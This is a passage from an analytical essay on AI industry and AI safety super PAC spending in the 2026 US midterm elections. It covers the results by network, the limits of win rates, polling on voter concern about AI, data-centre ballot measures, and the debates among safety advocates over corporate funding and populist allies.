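Neither network is fully open about its money. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that Public First's super PACs had received at least $5.5 million from donors whose names the non-profit kept secret. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future named its donors but later routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

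### The November results

After New York, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, so its list of winners is a poor guide to how many opponents of regulation it helped elect.

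Among competitive races, it spent the most supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

The table shows the candidates Gage names for each network, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Network | Party | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | None |
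| Public First | Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |
| Leading the Future | Democrats | Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | None |
| Leading the Future | Republicans | None | Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |

All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. A candidate's party therefore predicted the result much better than the network backing the candidate did. In Florida's 25th district, the Republican backed by Public First lost to the Democrat backed by Leading the Future.

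Public First still gained some useful allies. Wiener wrote California's SB-53, and Rutinel sponsored what Curi calls the nation's first comprehensive AI bill. In Hall and Deardorff's terms, these are members a group can help for years. But the Public First network may not have decided either race. San Francisco was going to elect a Democrat anyway, and Rutinel unseated a Republican in a year when many Republicans lost.

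### Win rates and a national swing

A super PAC can make its record look better by backing likely winners, as White (2026) shows for Fairshake in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Fairshake's spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White separated the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

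Supporting near-certain winners can still be worthwhile because it rewards loyal members and may bring access, as mentioning donors did in the experiment with congressional offices. But a win rate does not measure either benefit.

The early tally in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) sometimes overstates how badly AI money did in the general election. AI and crypto super PACs lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. More than 85% of that was crypto money in one Senate race in Ohio. AI groups spent only about $7 million on the losing side, across six races, including nearly $1 million from Public First. White notes that the AI groups also disagree about regulation, so a win for one can be a defeat for another.

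Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, ran ads that attacked candidates over AI itself. Guardrails Alliance's donors include AI workers and teachers' unions, and Democratic campaigners lead Tomorrow Together. Gage reports that all 11 of the groups' targets lost, but this counts Jon Husted, the Republican in Ohio, twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans.

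Ten losses out of ten are weaker evidence of the money's effect than they appear, because a national swing moves many close races in the same direction. The chance of ten losses would be 1 in 1,024 if each race were a separate coin toss, but 1 in 2 if a single swing decided them all. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the national swing. A better test would compare the change in the Republican vote in the targeted districts with the change in similar districts where neither group spent money.

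Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", although most of the Republicans it backed had also lost. Leading the Future, which still has more than $20 million, said it was committed to several election cycles and called 2028 the real test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

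Even if the spending changed no results, it may change how politicians behave. White argues that much of these super PACs' power comes from lawmakers' fear of them, which the November results should reduce. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's PACs. In the earlier example, if members now think a hostile campaign would lose them 2 points instead of 10, the average loss from sponsoring an AI bill falls from 1 point to 0.2. That would help advocates of regulation even if the Democratic wave, rather than their own spending, defeated the industry's candidates.

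### What voters cared about

Poll results seem to conflict on whether AI mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5% named either as their most important issue. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem.

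These results are compatible because a voter can call many issues crucial but only one the most important. If every voter had five crucial issues and ranked AI fifth, 100% would call AI crucial and none would call it the most important. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also reports that more voters cited government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war than cited AI. So the exit poll is evidence that voters were thinking about AI, but not that it decided many votes.

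AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending, just ahead of crime, so campaigns evidently thought it could win some votes. Carson argues that politics is about "stitching together intense voters". Small groups who care strongly about guns or abortion have swung elections before, but nobody has yet shown that a similar group exists for AI.

Voters were clearest about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. They voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, limited projects whose developers want tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). These votes are much better evidence of voters' opinions than the congressional results, because the ballot questions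 were only about data centres.

They are weaker evidence of concern about long-term risk, because people can oppose a data centre for its noise, water use or effect on electricity bills. A company that pays for its own power and water might satisfy these opponents without making its AI any safer. Bans could slow AI development if enough places adopt them, but companies can build where there is no ban.

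Many Americans have wider worries about AI. In a January survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), 69% expected smarter-than-human AI to be mostly harmful, and 57% said AI was advancing too fast. A few campaigns appealed to these fears directly. One ad in Montana featured the researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. In Michigan, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligence and won a Senate seat. His victory shows that a candidate can take this position and win in a good year for Democrats, but it doesn't show that the position gained him any votes.

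The election's effect on AI law will probably be larger than AI's effect on the result. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, though President Trump would have to sign it. If it becomes law, safety groups will have benefited from a Democratic victory that was mostly about other issues, and they should be careful about crediting the law to their campaign spending.

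### Company money and populist allies

Safety advocates disagree about whether to accept help from AI companies. The practical argument for accepting it is that Leading the Future would otherwise have faced far less opposition. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 to Public First, told Transformer that the industry's political spending motivated the donation. Carson's two organisations have different policies on this, as Americans for Responsible Innovation takes no money from for-profit corporations.

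The objection is that a company and its allies may want different laws. In October, a draft AI bill by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considered it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than an existing proposal in Congress. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Public First opposes overriding state law without a strong federal standard. If Anthropic promotes such a bill, Public First will have to decide whether the standard is strong enough while relying on Anthropic for a large share of its non-profit's income.

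Some advocates now oppose Anthropic openly. The day before the company first sold shares to the public in November, the Center for AI Safety led a statement criticising the risks Anthropic was taking. More than 1,000 people have signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, 2026). This opposition reflects a disagreement over strategy. Some advocates want every developer to stop making AI more capable, and they see Anthropic's donations as coming from a company whose work is part of the danger. Others want the most responsible developers to stay ahead, so the donations look helpful to them.

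Advocates also disagree about whether to ally with people who are angry at the AI industry for other reasons. Gage calls one such movement the AI populists. They think the main problem is who controls AI, and they use campaigns against data centres to build support for wider limits on the industry's power. They offer safety groups large numbers of voters who turn up, which briefings and research reports rarely do. But even some populists think data centres are the wrong issue to attach to AI regulation.

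The alliance could make AI a more partisan issue. Tomorrow Together attacked only Republicans, and Jacobson and colleagues' study of state laws suggests that a choice of allies can quickly divide legislators. Public First tried to avoid this by backing both parties, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. One critic, commenting on Transformer's article about Public First's donors, accused the group of supporting "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety". But a group that abandons Republicans after one bad year may have few allies in Congress when the party next holds a majority.

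Populist hostility to AI money can also hurt safety groups that accept it. Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make such money politically toxic, and Lasher treated the two companies alike in his speech even though one was associated with stricter rules. Future candidates might decide that support from Public First would lose them more votes than it gained.

The allies may also want different things from the new Congress. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that progressives favour moratoriums and protection for workers, while Democrats closer to the safety lobby want independent audits of leading models and limits on chip exports. A single bill could contain both sets of measures, but if party leaders have to drop something, voters are more likely to notice the loss of a limit on data centres than the loss of an audit requirement.
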